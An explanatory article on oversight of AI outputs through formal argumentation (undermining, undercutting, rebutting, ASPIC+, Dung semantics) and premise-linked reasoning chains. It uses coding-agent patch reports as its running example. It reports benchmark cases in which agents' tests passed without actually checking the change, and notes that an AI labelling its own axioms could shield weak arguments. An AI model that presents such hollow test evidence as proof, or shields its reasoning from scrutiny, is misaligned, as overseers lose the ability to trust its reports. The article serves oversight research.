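# Structuring AI outputs so that overseers can attack their premises, inferences or conclusions

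## What an overseer can attack in an argument

An argument offers reasons for a claim. The reasons are its premises, the claim is its conclusion, and the step from the premises to the conclusion is its inference. Anyone who doubts an argument can deny a premise, deny that the premises support the conclusion, or argue for an incompatible conclusion. Philosophers distinguished these moves in the second half of the twentieth century, with courtrooms and everyday perception in mind, and computer scientists later defined them exactly. An overseer, the person or trusted system that must decide whether to accept an AI system's output, can make the same moves if the output shows its premises and steps, which ordinary prose often does not. It is an open question whether showing them helps overseers reach correct verdicts.

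### The oversight problem

Oversight is hardest where AI would be most useful. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, on work at New York University and Anthropic, describes the aim as getting language models to reliably answer factual questions that no human could otherwise answer. One of its examples is a model that proposes candidate molecules for treating a new disease. The proposal is worth very little if nobody can tell whether to trust it, and the overseer cannot check it by redoing work that no human could do.

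Length causes the same trouble even when the overseer has the expertise. A programmer may understand every line of a large change to a program and still not have the days it would take to review them all. The overseer therefore has to choose where to look, and free text gives little help with that choice. Many models write out a chain of thought, a running text of intermediate steps, before they answer. Text puts these steps in a single sequence, but an argument can have separate branches. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the American philosopher Pollock describes an argument that establishes P, separately establishes that P implies Q, and then concludes Q. The order of the two sub-arguments makes no difference, but anyone who writes them down has to choose an order. Pollock preferred to draw a graph with arrows to each conclusion from the statements that support it. Without such arrows, a reader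 who finds a mistake in a model's reasoning often cannot tell whether the answer depends on it or whether the model later abandoned the idea.

In one proposal, called debate, another AI system looks for the weak points in an argument. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who is a person or a weaker model, hears both and then decides. The judge is the overseer, and the debaters help because each gains by finding flaws in the other's case.

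### Three attacks on one report

Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs software on its own, has changed a function in a program. It reports that the patch is safe to merge because all tests pass. The premise is that all tests pass, and the conclusion is that the patch is safe to merge. The inference appears only in the word "because".

That inference is defeasible, meaning that it normally holds but has exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes such arguments as rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so their premises can be true and their conclusion false. A strict, or deductive, inference has no exceptions. If John was in Holland Park this morning and Holland Park is in London, then John was in London this morning. Modgil and Prakken use this example in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* to show that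 a deductive argument can still be wrong, but only because one of its grounds is wrong. An overseer could dispute that John was in the park, but could not accept both grounds and still deny that he was in London.

Passing tests does not guarantee safety in the way that being in Holland Park guarantees being in London, so the agent's report is open to all three attacks that *Computational Argumentation* (Prakken, 2025) distinguishes. Undermining attacks a premise. Undercutting attacks the inference by pointing to a special circumstance in which the premises do not support the conclusion. Rebutting argues for a conclusion that conflicts with the original one.

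| Attack | Objection to the report | What it leaves standing | What the overseer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undermining | The run skipped three tests | Passing tests are still a good sign in general, and the patch may be safe | The test log, or a fresh run |
| Undercutting | The tests never run the changed function | All tests did pass, and the patch may be safe | A record of which code the tests ran, and some grasp of what they check |
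| Rebutting | The patched build crashed under random inputs | All tests did pass, and passing tests are still a good sign in general | A working build, inputs that set off the fault, and grounds for blaming the patch |

These objections support different verdicts. An overseer who learns about the skipped tests, or learns that the tests never run the function, has one less reason to think the patch is safe but no new evidence that it is unsafe. The sensible response is to hold the merge and ask for better evidence. The crash is evidence that the patch is unsafe, though it doesn't indicate where the agent's reasoning went wrong.

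Rebutting and undercutting also differ in how the agent can answer them. Pollock observes that only rebutting is symmetrical. If an overseer points to the crash, the agent can point back to the passing tests, and someone must then decide which of the two opposing arguments is stronger (argumentation theory has rules for this). But if the overseer points out that no test runs the changed function, pointing back to the passing tests doesn't answer the objection.

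Undermining takes the least work of the three attacks in this example, since the evidence is already in the log. Rebutting takes more work, and the objection is itself an argument that can fail. The crash is no evidence against the patch if the old build crashes on the same inputs. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a project that strengthens the tests of a coding benchmark, gives an example of a sound rebuttal. An agent had to make a class in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, work properly when other classes inherit from it. The agent changed one method but not the others that also create objects. The original tests covered only the common ways of creating an object, so the patch didn't fail until someone thought to test the subclasses.

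A failed search for a rebuttal proves less than a successful one. *Decided or Open?* (2026) notes that such generated tests can show that a patch is wrong, but passing them does not show that it is correct. If a program runs on random inputs all night without crashing, the overseer has one more defeasible argument that it is safe, and can attack that argument in the same three ways.

### The target that a two-way split misses

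Suppose an AI argues that a patch works because the tests passed. An overseer who thinks of an argument as premises plus a conclusion will check whether the tests passed and whether there is any sign that the patch is broken. Both checks can find no problem even when the tests have nothing to do with the change. The fault is then in the inference from the premise to the conclusion, which neither check covers.

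*SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes a task on the security scanner Vuls in which the agent tested a function that was irrelevant to the reported bug. A grading script that checked only whether the tests passed gave full marks. A second grader, which compared the logic of the tests with the bug report, caught the problem. In another case, on the automation tool Ansible, the agent's tests failed on the old code and passed on the new code, as tests of a fix should. But they failed on the old code because the test file imported something that did not exist there yet, so no test had run, and they would have failed on any earlier version whether or not it had the bug.

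Tests can also run the right function without checking that it works. *SWE Atlas* (2026) evaluated agents' tests by breaking the code on purpose. In one task, on the document manager paperless-ngx, it replaced the whole body of a mail-handling function with a single instruction to return zero. GPT-5.4's tests still passed. They used a scenario in which the messages had already been seen, so all three checks held whether the function worked or did nothing. A coverage report, which lists the lines of code that the tests run, would have shown the function as covered. To challenge a claim based on these tests, an overseer has to understand what they compare, which is much harder than reading a log.

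*Done, But Still Working* (2026) gives an idea of how often the step fails. It looked at 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model of modest size, and took the first of the agent's own tests that passed in each run. The premise "my test passed" was therefore always true. In 52 percent of the runs, the agent had run the module or file that holds the benchmark's hidden tests, and 28 percent of the patches from those runs still failed the hidden tests. Where the agent had run other tests from the same project, 40 percent failed. An overseer who checked only whether the agent had reported its test results truthfully would have found no fault in any of these runs.

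Better tests are hard to produce. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI systems write test suites for 619 tasks and ran the suites against a large collection of candidate patches. The best system's suites failed on the buggy program and passed on the reference fix in 59 percent of tasks, but they also accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones in only 9 percent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls a test that cannot refute a wrong patch a "weak oracle", and cites an audit of the benchmark SWE-bench that found 345 patches wrongly labelled as passing. These results show that the step from passing tests to a correct patch is often weak, but they don't measure how well a human overseer would do if someone pointed to that step.

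Modgil and Prakken defend treating the inference as a separate target from the premises and conclusion. The alternative is to make the argument deductive by adding a premise such as "if all tests pass, the patch is safe". The complaint that the tests never run the function then becomes a denial of that premise. Modgil and Prakken answer that some researchers have found such rewriting prone to counterintuitive results, and that there is merit in modelling how people actually argue, which is by jumping to conclusions that they may have to take back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds another difficulty in its discussion of scientific laws. For a premise to hold without exception, it would have to list every exception, including those that nobody has met or imagined yet.

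An overseer who checks only the stated premises will miss any premise the agent left out, and has to know to examine the inference itself. The objection that a faulty inference can be rewritten as a missing premise therefore matters less for oversight than it seems to, because the rewriting helps only if somebody does it.

The wording does affect where the same evidence attacks an argument, and therefore what the attack is called. Suppose the agent had written that the test program reported success, so all tests passed, so the patch is safe. "All tests passed" is now an intermediate conclusion, and the skipped tests rebut it, where before they undermined a premise. Modgil and Prakken's example of John changes in the same way if the speaker supports the claim about Holland Park by saying he saw John there while jogging.

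### Where the distinctions come from

The idea that an argument has a part between its premises and its conclusion owes much to the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958). *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) retells the book's best-known example. Someone claims that Harry is a British subject and, when asked for support, offers the datum that Harry was born in Bermuda. Toulmin thought the speaker should then be asked, "How do you get there?" The answer is what he called a warrant, a general rule that licenses the step from datum to claim. Here the warrant is that birth in Bermuda usually makes someone British. The rule has exceptions, for example if Harry's parents were aliens or if he has become an American. In the patch example, the unstated warrant is that a patch which passes the project's tests is generally safe to merge.

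Toulmin called such exceptions "rebuttals", which can mislead a modern reader, because an exception that sets the warrant aside is closer to what theorists now call undercutting. Pollock introduced the clear distinction between rebutting and undercutting in work of 1970 and 1974. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, illustrates it with an object that looks red. Its look is a good reason to believe that it is red, until the observer learns that red lights are shining on it. This information breaks the connection between the object's look and its colour, but gives no reason to think that it has some other colour, since red objects look red in red light too. Pollock called such information an undercutting defeater, as opposed to a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to deny the conclusion.

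Pollock held that these were the only two kinds. He did not include attacks on premises because his theory treats the starting points of reasoning as given and undefeated. For a single thinker, he took those starting points to be perceptual input. That assumption may be fair for someone looking at a red object, but it does not fit an AI system's report, which starts from assertions that may be false.

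Attacks on premises became prominent around 1993, when, according to Prakken's *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation*, groups in London and Toulouse began to build arguments purely by deduction from information that might contradict itself. Because every inference was deductive, an argument could go wrong only in its premises. One of these groups borrowed Pollock's word "undercut" for an attack on a premise, and part of the literature still uses it that way. Prakken and Horty object to the purely deductive approach in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, quoting Pollock: "All interesting reasoning outside mathematics involves defeasible steps." ASPIC+, a framework that grew out of a European research project of 2004 to 2007, accommodates both traditions. It allows both certain and uncertain premises, and both strict and defeasible inferences,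 so it covers undermining, undercutting and rebutting.

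## How formal argumentation decides which claims survive

After finding an objection, an overseer still has to decide what to believe. Someone may have an answer to the objection, or two arguments may contradict each other with no reason to prefer either. Formal argumentation provides a procedure for these cases. It takes a set of arguments and the attacks among them, and outputs the set of arguments that a cautious reader can accept.

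### Acceptance in Dung's framework

In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) ignored what arguments contain and considered only which arguments attack which. The resulting argumentation framework is a set of arguments and an attack relation between them, which can be drawn as a graph with arguments as nodes and attacks as arrows.

Dung illustrates the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best" with a quarrel between two people, I and A, whose countries are at war. I says that A's government is blocking negotiations because it does not recognise I's government (argument i₁). A replies that I's government does not recognise A's government either, so I's government is itself to blame (argument a). I answers that A's government is a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising it (argument i₂). The arguments i₁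 and a attack each other, i₂ attacks a, and nothing attacks i₂.

An argument X is acceptable with respect to a set S if, for every argument that attacks X, some member of S attacks that attacker. In other words, S can defend X. Dung writes F(S) for the set of all arguments that S can defend. The grounded extension is the smallest set that F leaves unchanged. With finitely many arguments, anyone can compute it by starting from the empty set and applying F until nothing new appears:

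- F(∅) = {i₂}. The empty set attacks nothing, so it can defend only an argument that has no attackers.
- F({i₂}) = {i₁, i₂}. The only attacker of i₁ is a, and i₂ attacks a.
- F({i₁, i₂}) = {i₁, i₂}. Nothing has changed, so this is the grounded extension.

The return of i₁ is called reinstatement, which happens when an argument that had a successful attacker becomes acceptable again because another argument defeats that attacker. The computation must start from the empty set, since otherwise an argument could be accepted because it defends itself. Dung's second example has two arguments about President Nixon: he was not a pacifist because he was a Republican, and he was a pacifist because he was a Quaker. Each argument could defend itself by attacking the other. But F(∅) is empty, so the grounded extension is empty, and a cautious reasoner draws no conclusion about Nixon's pacifism.

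Prakken calls an argument justified if it belongs to the grounded extension, overruled if a justified argument defeats it, and defensible otherwise. Defensible arguments can still block other arguments, and Prakken mentions the nickname "zombie arguments" for them. Suppose Dixon is a Republican, and so not a pacifist, but is also a Quaker, and so a pacifist who owns no gun. Someone also argues that Dixon has a gun because he lives in Chicago. The Quaker argument is not justified, because the Republican argument against it is equally strong. But no justified argument defeats it either, so it still blocks the conclusion that Dixon has a gun. If an overseer uses grounded semantics to evaluate AI outputs, an unresolved objection can likewise block a claim indefinitely.

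Preferred semantics is less cautious. It selects the largest sets of arguments that contain no internal attacks and defend all their members. Nixon's case has two such sets, one for each view. This approach can support conclusions that grounded semantics does not. In another of Prakken's examples, Brigt Rykkje's birth in Holland suggests he is Dutch, his name suggests he is Norwegian, and people of either nationality typically like ice skating. Both preferred sets contain an argument that he likes ice skating, but the grounded extension contains none. Prakken thinks the right degree of caution depends on the purpose, since a court deciding on guilt should be sceptical, while a software agent with two conflicting goals can sensibly pursue one of them. An overseer deciding whether to merge a patch is closer to the court's position.

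### The parts of an argument in ASPIC+

A bare graph does not show why one argument attacks another. An overseer looking at an arrow cannot tell whether it points at a premise, a conclusion or the step between them. ASPIC+, which Prakken published in 2010 and Modgil and Prakken explained in their tutorial of 2014, builds the graph from the contents of the arguments. Its users have to supply three things:

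- **A knowledge base.** It contains axioms, which nobody can attack, and ordinary premises, which anybody can.
- **Inference rules.** Strict rules use the arrow → and defeasible rules use ⇒.
- **Names for the defeasible rules.** The name of a rule r, written n(r), is itself a sentence, meaning "rule r applies". This lets an argument have the conclusion that some rule does not apply.

Any item in the knowledge base is an argument on its own. If there are arguments for all of a rule's conditions, applying the rule combines them into a larger argument for the rule's conclusion. The smaller arguments are its subarguments, and an attack on any of them also attacks the larger argument.

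ASPIC+ then defines each kind of attack exactly. In the table, Conc(A) is the conclusion of argument A, −φ is the negation of φ, and B′ is a subargument of B, possibly B itself.

| Attack by A on B | Definition | When it is a defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining | Conc(A) = −φ, where φ is an ordinary premise of B | A is not weaker than φ |
| Rebutting | Conc(A) = −φ, where B′ reaches φ by a defeasible rule | A is not weaker than B′ |
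| Undercutting | Conc(A) = −n(r), where r is the defeasible rule that B′ applies last | Always |

Dung's procedure takes a graph that contains only the defeats. An argument that uses only axioms and strict rules, such as a mathematical proof, cannot be attacked.

### Why an undercut needs no strength

Whether an undermining or rebutting attack succeeds depends on a ranking of the arguments, which ASPIC+ does not provide. Modgil and Prakken mention the reliability of sensors or witnesses as possible grounds for ranking premises, and probability, recency or legal precedence as possible grounds for ranking rules. Either kind of attack succeeds unless the attacking argument is weaker than its target, so two equally strong arguments that rebut each other also defeat each other.

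An undercut instead gives a reason to think that the rule does not apply in this case. It does not compete with its target, because a rule that does not apply gives no support, however reliable it usually is. To answer the objection that no test runs the changed function, the agent has to attack the objection itself, for example by showing that some test does. Undercuts are therefore powerful even when the evidence for them is thin, and a system that counts every proposed undercut as an argument will reject many sound claims until somebody answers the undercuts against them.

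Some attacks on premises also succeed regardless of the ranking. Modgil and Prakken discuss premises that someone assumes only because there is no evidence against them, such as "there are no known crashes". A report of a crash defeats this premise, and the premise cannot be used against the report because it depended on there being no such report.

### Ranking chains of reasoning

Arguments usually have several steps of different strength, so ranking whole arguments requires a rule. Modgil and Prakken define two. The last-link ordering compares the last defeasible rules that the arguments use. The weakest-link ordering compares all their defeasible rules and ordinary premises, and ranks each argument by its weakest elements.

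A dispute in a university library shows how the last-link and weakest-link orderings differ. Snoring counts as misbehaviour, and the library may deny access to people who misbehave. But the snorer is a professor, and the library may not deny access to professors. Suppose the rule on misbehaviour is the strongest, the rule on professors comes next, and the rule that snoring is misbehaviour is the weakest. Suppose also that the evidence of snoring is weaker than the evidence that the person is a professor. The last-link ordering compares only the two rules about access, so the argument for denying access wins. The weakest-link ordering also considers the evidence and the step from snoring to misbehaviour, so the argument against denying access wins.

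Modgil and Prakken report that some researchers favour last-link for legal rules, because the real conflict is between the two rules about access. For claims of fact, weakest-link seems more intuitive. Their example has the same structure: a person born in Scotland is probably Scottish, and Scots usually like whisky, but this person loves fitness, and fitness lovers usually don't like whisky. Doubt about whether the person is Scottish should carry over to the conclusion about whisky. Most of what an overseer has to check in an AI output is also factual, so weakest-link is the better default. Under last-link, a model could reach its last step through a long series of guesses without making its argument any weaker.

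Weakest-link has a limit of its own, because it does not count how many doubtful steps an argument has. Ten steps that each hold nine times in ten, independently of one another, all hold together only about 35 percent of the time. The ordering ranks the chain no lower than a single step of the same strength. (Systems that give arguments numerical strengths can treat this differently.)

Even a sensible ordering gives bad results if it compares the wrong arguments. An abstract example from Prakken can be adapted to a test run. A coding agent argues that its summary mentions no skipped tests, so no tests were skipped, so the full suite ran. The opposing argument is that the log lists three skipped tests, so some tests were skipped. Suppose the overseer uses last-link, trusts the log more than the summary, and trusts the step from "no tests were skipped" to "the full suite ran" most of all. The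 log then defeats the claim that no tests were skipped. But if the overseer compares the log with the agent's whole argument, the whole argument is stronger, because its last step is the most trusted. The overseer would then accept that the full suite ran while rejecting the only reason for thinking so. ASPIC+ prevents this by comparing the attacker with the subargument it contradicts, but a bare graph doesn't record which subargument that is.

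Plain assertions also cause a problem under last-link, because an argument with no defeasible steps outranks any argument that has one. Suppose that "all tests passed" is an ordinary premise, and the overseer infers from the log, by a defeasible rule, that some did not. The overseer's attack fails, however reliable the log is, because the agent's claim involves no inference. The overseer can avoid this by recording the claim as an inference: the agent reported that all tests passed, so presumably they did. Both arguments then use a defeasible rule, and the overseer can rank the log's rule higher. Modgil and Prakken describe a similar device, in which a disputable fact becomes a defeasible rule with nothing on its left side.

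An overseer may also be unsure of the ranking. Yuste-Ginel (2026), in *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks*, considers two arguments that rebut each other when nobody knows which is stronger. Either the first defeats the second, the second defeats the first, or they defeat each other. At least one argument is defeated in every case, so an overseer who is unsure of the ranking still cannot accept both.

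### The patch in four situations

The patch example from the previous section shows how these definitions work together. It needs four defeasible rules:

- d₁: all tests passed ⇒ the patch is safe
- d₂: the patched build crashed under random inputs ⇒ the patch is not safe
- d₃: the coverage report shows no test running the changed function ⇒ d₁ does not apply
- d₄: the tests run that function in a separate process, which the coverage tool does not track ⇒ d₃ does not apply

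The four resulting arguments are Tests, Crash, Coverage and Process. Everything on the left of the rules is an ordinary premise. All the premises are equally strong, and so are all the rules, so Tests and Crash are equal under either ordering. Nothing attacks the premises, so they are always in the grounded extension, and the table omits them.

| Situation | Defeats | Computing the grounded extension | Verdict |
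|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal between equals | Tests and Crash defeat each other | F(∅) = ∅ | Neither "safe" nor "not safe" is justified |
| Undercut alone | Coverage defeats Tests | F(∅) = {Coverage}, then no change | "Safe" has lost its support, and there is no argument for "not safe" |
| Rebuttal and undercut | Tests and Crash defeat each other, and Coverage defeats Tests | F(∅) = {Coverage}, then {Coverage, Crash} | "Not safe" is justified |
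| Undercut that is itself defeated | Coverage defeats Tests, and Process defeats Coverage | F(∅) = {Process}, then {Process, Tests} | "Safe" is justified |

When the undercut stands alone, the conclusion "the patch is safe" is overruled under Prakken's definitions. This means only that the one argument for the conclusion has failed, so the conclusion could still be true. Software that treated overruled claims as false would report the patch as dangerous merely because nobody had tested it properly.

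Rebuttal and undercut together produce the same graph as Dung's quarrel, with Coverage in place of the remark about terrorism. The undercut breaks the tie, even though it doesn't address whether the patch is safe. It has a larger effect if the overseer ranks passing tests above the crash. The crash alone is then too weak to defeat Tests, and the patch counts as safe. Adding the coverage report defeats Tests regardless of the ranking, so the weaker argument from the crash determines the verdict.

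In the last situation, Process reinstates Tests, although whether people restore their trust in the same way is an empirical question. Defeating an undercut brings back only the argument that the undercut had removed, and other arguments may still attack it. If the crash is also on record, Tests and Crash are deadlocked again, and only Process is justified.

All these verdicts depend on which arguments someone has put forward. The same procedure gives a different answer if the coverage report is missing or if nobody knows how the coverage tool works.

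### Attacking a conclusion that follows strictly

ASPIC+ allows rebuttals only against conclusions that come from defeasible rules. Anyone who objects to a strict conclusion has to attack one of the claims behind it. Prakken describes an example that Caminada and colleagues use to challenge this restriction. John says that Bob will attend two conferences, AAMAS and IJCAI, because both have accepted his papers. Mary objects that Bob's budget of £1,000 pays for only one foreign trip. Her objection contradicts "Bob will attend both", but that conclusion follows strictly from "Bob will attend AAMAS" and "Bob will attend IJCAI". Under ASPIC+, Mary has to say that Bob will attend IJCAI and therefore not AAMAS, or the reverse, although she doesn't know which he will choose.

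An overseer can easily end up in Mary's position. For example, an agent reports that each of two modules in a program works and concludes that both do. The overseer runs them together and finds an error, which means at least one is broken, but can't tell which. ASPIC−, the variant Caminada and colleagues proposed, lets the overseer attack the conclusion that both work, because it permits rebuttals of strict conclusions as long as the argument contains something defeasible.

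The case for the restriction comes from requirements that Caminada and Amgoud set out in 2007. A set of accepted conclusions should not contain a contradiction or lead to one by strict rules. Whatever follows strictly from accepted conclusions should also be accepted, and accepting an argument should mean accepting its subarguments. Modgil and Prakken give the example of a man who wears a ring, and so is presumably married, but is also a party animal, and so is presumably a bachelor. Strict rules say that married people are not bachelors and that bachelors are not married. If objectors may attack strict conclusions, the argument that he is a bachelor can defend itself by attacking the derived conclusion that he is not one, and the argument that he is married can defend itself in the same way. Preferred semantics may then accept that he is both married and a bachelor.

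The restriction prevents this only if the contrapositive of every strict rule is also a rule. Suppose the rules say that married people are not bachelors but leave out that bachelors are not married, and the party-animal rule is the stronger of the two defeasible rules. Under last-link, the argument that he is not a bachelor is then too weak to defeat the argument that he is. No other attack is possible, so the system accepts both "bachelor" and "not a bachelor".

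ASPIC− meets the four requirements under grounded semantics if the user ranks every pair of defeasible rules. For an overseer who already prefers grounded semantics, this largely answers the consistency objection, though ranking every pair may be hard in practice. Cramer and Friese (2026), in *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support*, extend the result to a version of preferred semantics. Their framework records which arguments each strict conclusion rests on. If an accepted argument defeats the conclusion, the framework rejects one of the supporting arguments, and never one that is stronger than those it keeps. With the two modules, it would reject the argument with the weaker evidence. The framework also keeps arguments about unrelated subjects from affecting each other, so a contradiction in one part of a long output would not change the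 verdicts on the rest.

Prakken has questioned whether the requirements should always hold. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one prize, it is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but not that they will all lose. He argues that a strict step can add up the doubts in its premises, and he proposes allowing rebuttals of strict conclusions that combine at least two fallible arguments. Similarly, an overseer can have good reason to accept each of a report's thousand claims and still reject the statement that the report contains no errors.

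### Treating every attack as an attack on an assumption

Assumption-based argumentation (ABA) does without three kinds of attack. Its rules are all strict, some of its statements are assumptions, and each assumption has a contrary. To attack an argument is to argue for the contrary of one of its assumptions. Prakken describes a translation by Dung and Thang that turns defeasible rules into this form. The rule d₁ becomes a strict rule with extra conditions:

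d₁ applies, all tests passed, nothing shows that the patch is not safe → the patch is safe

The first and last conditions are assumptions. The coverage report attacks the assumption that d₁ applies, and the crash attacks the assumption that nothing shows the patch is unsafe. If "all tests passed" is also an assumption, the skipped tests attack it.

Dung and Thang proved that the translation preserves the accepted conclusions under grounded, preferred and stable semantics (under stable semantics, the accepted arguments attack all the others). Their proof covers a special case of ASPIC+ without preferences, and whether ABA can reproduce all of ASPIC+ is an open question. Supporters value ABA because it keeps the formal theory simpler.

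An overseer loses little when an argument is translated into ABA, because the premises, inferences and conclusions can each still be attacked through a separate assumption. ABA may even help, because the translation adds the missing assumption to every defeasible rule, even where nobody had noticed it was missing. An AI system that listed assumptions without such a procedure could omit some.

### What an output has to mark

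None of these procedures can run on ordinary prose until someone has identified the arguments in it. An output ready for them must mark its premises, so that an objector can deny one, and name its inference steps, because an undercut attacks a particular step. It must also separate strict steps from defeasible ones, so that an objector can tell whether an exception would count against the argument or whether only its premises are open to doubt.

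The output also has to show which conclusions depend on which premises, so that an overseer who doubts one premise can find out what else is in doubt. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel (2026), in *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises*, studied argumentation when it is uncertain which premises or rules are available. Removing a premise removes every argument built on it, and a graph that treats each argument as separately present or absent cannot express this. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel proved that such graphs capture less than ASPIC+ does, and that adding dependencies between arguments closes the gap.

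The labels are themselves claims, and a wrong one can protect a bad argument. Nobody can undermine a doubtful statement that an AI system lists as an axiom, or undercut a rule of thumb that it marks as strict. Modgil and Prakken also let users shield a defeasible rule from attack by leaving it unnamed. This is convenient for someone designing a system, but if the AI under review chose the names, it could use the same option to shield its own weak rules.

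Designers sometimes deliberately protect claims from attack by entering them as axioms. In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026) use ASPIC+ to decide whether a household robot or assistant may do something that affects several people. They recommend entering non-moral facts as axioms, to separate moral questions from factual ones. A resident could then argue that an action's effect on her privacy outweighs its benefit to someone else, but could not dispute the robot's account of what had happened in the house. An overseer who also wants to check the facts would have to enter them as ordinary premises, and should not let the system under review make that choice.

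## Writing outputs as numbered steps with stated premises

Numbering the steps of an answer lets an overseer refer to a specific step, but it does not show what that step depends on. Premise links connect each step to the earlier steps it uses, which turns a linear chain of thought into a graph whose steps an overseer can attack separately.

### From a chain to a graph

Suppose Ana buys three loose pens and four boxes of six pencils, then gives away a third of the pencils. A model is asked how many items she has left and makes a mistake in its third step.

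| Step | Depends on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Four boxes of six make 24 pencils | The problem | Correct |
| 2. Ana has 3 pens | The problem | Correct |
| 3. A third of 24 is 6, so she gives away 6 pencils | The problem and step 1 | Wrong in itself |
| 4. 24 − 6 = 18 pencils remain | Steps 1 and 3 | Sound, but inherits the error |
| 5. 18 + 3 = 21 items remain | Steps 2 and 4 | Sound, but inherits the error |

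*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls a solution with links of this kind a premise-augmented reasoning chain, or PARC. It defines the premises of a step s as a set P of earlier steps that meets two conditions. F(s | P) is 1 if a checker can verify s from P alone, and 0 if not.

- Verifiability: F(s | P) = 1.
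- Minimality: F(s | P without p) = 0 for every p in P.

Steps 2 and 4 are the premises of step 5. Without step 2, a checker cannot tell where the 3 comes from. Adding step 1 would break minimality, because step 5 does not directly use the number 24. Neither condition requires the premises to be true. Step 4 follows from steps 1 and 3 even though step 3 is wrong, so an overseer can check whether a step follows without first deciding whether its premises are true.

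Most solutions come without links, so a model has to add them afterwards. In the aggregative method, the model reads the problem and everything up to the current step, then lists all of that step's premises at once. In the dyadic method, it decides separately whether each earlier step is a premise, so a solution of 150 steps would need more than 11,000 decisions. On correct solutions to grade-school problems, GPT-4o's precision (the share of its proposed links that were right) was lower with the dyadic method, at 75 percent compared with 89, but its recall (the share of the true links that it found) was higher, at 99 percent compared with 94. Models that judged one pair at a time tended to accept indirect dependencies, such as treating step 1 as a premise of step 5 because step 5 used step 4, which had used step 1.

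### Checking each step against its premises

Once the steps are linked to their premises, a model checks each step on its own for mathematical errors. It then checks whether the step is consistent with its premises, without seeing the rest of the solution. Finally, a program follows the links and marks every sound step that rests on a wrong one. Mukherjee and colleagues call these accumulation errors, and they call mistakes that arise in the step itself native errors. For comparison, a model labelled each step directly after seeing the whole solution up to that step.

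The test set, PERL, draws on four mathematics datasets: GSM8K (grade-school problems), MATH (competition problems), Orca-Math and MetaMathQA. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the solutions. The researchers sampled both correct and incorrect solutions, and had GPT-4o insert errors into some of the correct ones. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and found problems with four of the premise labels and five of the error labels.

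The table gives the range across the four datasets for three of the larger models, in percent.

| Model | Precision of links | Recall of links | Error accuracy, whole solution | Error accuracy, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70–81 | 96–98 | 64–71 | 73–82 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 73–84 | 89–95 | 63–65 | 70–79 |
| GPT-4o | 69–86 | 90–94 | 67–69 | 73–80 |

Mukherjee and colleagues summarise the gain in identifying errors as 6 to 16 percentage points, but individual results vary more. Qwen 2.5 72B gained 17 points on GSM8K, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 5 on MATH.

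Much of the gain comes from accumulation errors. On wrong GSM8K solutions, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 12 percent of these errors correctly when it saw the whole solution and 58 percent when it used premises. This improvement is partly mechanical, since a program can find the inherited errors once someone has found the original one. The figures for native errors better measure the ability to find the fault itself, and they rose less, from 61 to 75 percent for Llama 3.1 70B and from 48 to 55 percent for GPT-4o.

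The method also raises more false alarms. On correct MATH solutions, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96 to 78 percent, and GPT-4o's from 99 to 92. A person who follows up every flagged step would use some of the time the method saves to check correct steps.

Mukherjee and colleagues consider recall the more important measure of link quality, because a step can still be verified with an extra premise but not with a missing one. That is right for checking a single step, but extra links do harm when tracing errors, because the program flags any step with a wrong premise on its list. If the model lists a discarded guess as a premise of the final answer, a sound answer will look unsound. With precision near 70 percent on the harder datasets, about three in ten links could mislead an overseer this way.

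### Which attack fits which error

An overseer challenges an accumulation error by undermining, which means attacking a premise. The subtraction in step 4 is correct, so an overseer who objects to its result has to deny the premise that Ana gave away six pencils. Like the program that follows the links, ASPIC+ would count an attack on step 3 as an attack on steps 4 and 5 too, because they contain step 3 as a subargument.

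A logical inconsistency calls for undercutting, but mathematical inferences are strict, and ASPIC+ does not allow strict rules to be undercut. An overseer can still record the step as defeasible, because a model's statement that a step follows is only evidence that it does. This allows the objection that the step does not follow in this case.

Mathematical errors are harder to match to one kind of attack. If a model gets a third of 24 wrong, someone who works out that it is 8 has rebutted the model's answer by arguing for an incompatible conclusion, and has also shown that the model's inference fails. Models often confused mathematical errors with logical ones, so Mukherjee and colleagues merged the two for scoring. Their results therefore cannot show how often a checker would choose the right attack.

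An error is harder to locate when it comes from misreading the problem. If step 1 had wrongly listed eight pencils per box, the overseer would need to attack a premise that comes from the problem statement, but PARC defines links only to earlier steps. A format for oversight should therefore number the supplied facts as well.

### Longer outputs and newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2024, and the problems were mostly short. By contrast, *Reasoning Jury* (2026) examined 1,920 reasoning traces on problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, which averaged about 154 steps and 13,000 tokens each. A panel of four models flagged 3 percent of the steps as defective.

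In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) applied PARC's aggregative method to traces of this kind. Their system, ReasonDiag, uses GPT-5 to find the premises of each sentence, searches the web to check facts, and passes the logic to Z3, a program that tests whether a set of formal statements is consistent. On 13 long traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, ReasonDiag found 80 percent of the errors, but only 31 percent of the sentences it flagged contained errors. A plain prompt that asked GPT-5 whether each sentence contained an error found 66 percent of the errors, and 43 percent of the sentences it flagged contained errors. The researchers favoured recall because, they argued, a missed error sends the user back to the whole text.

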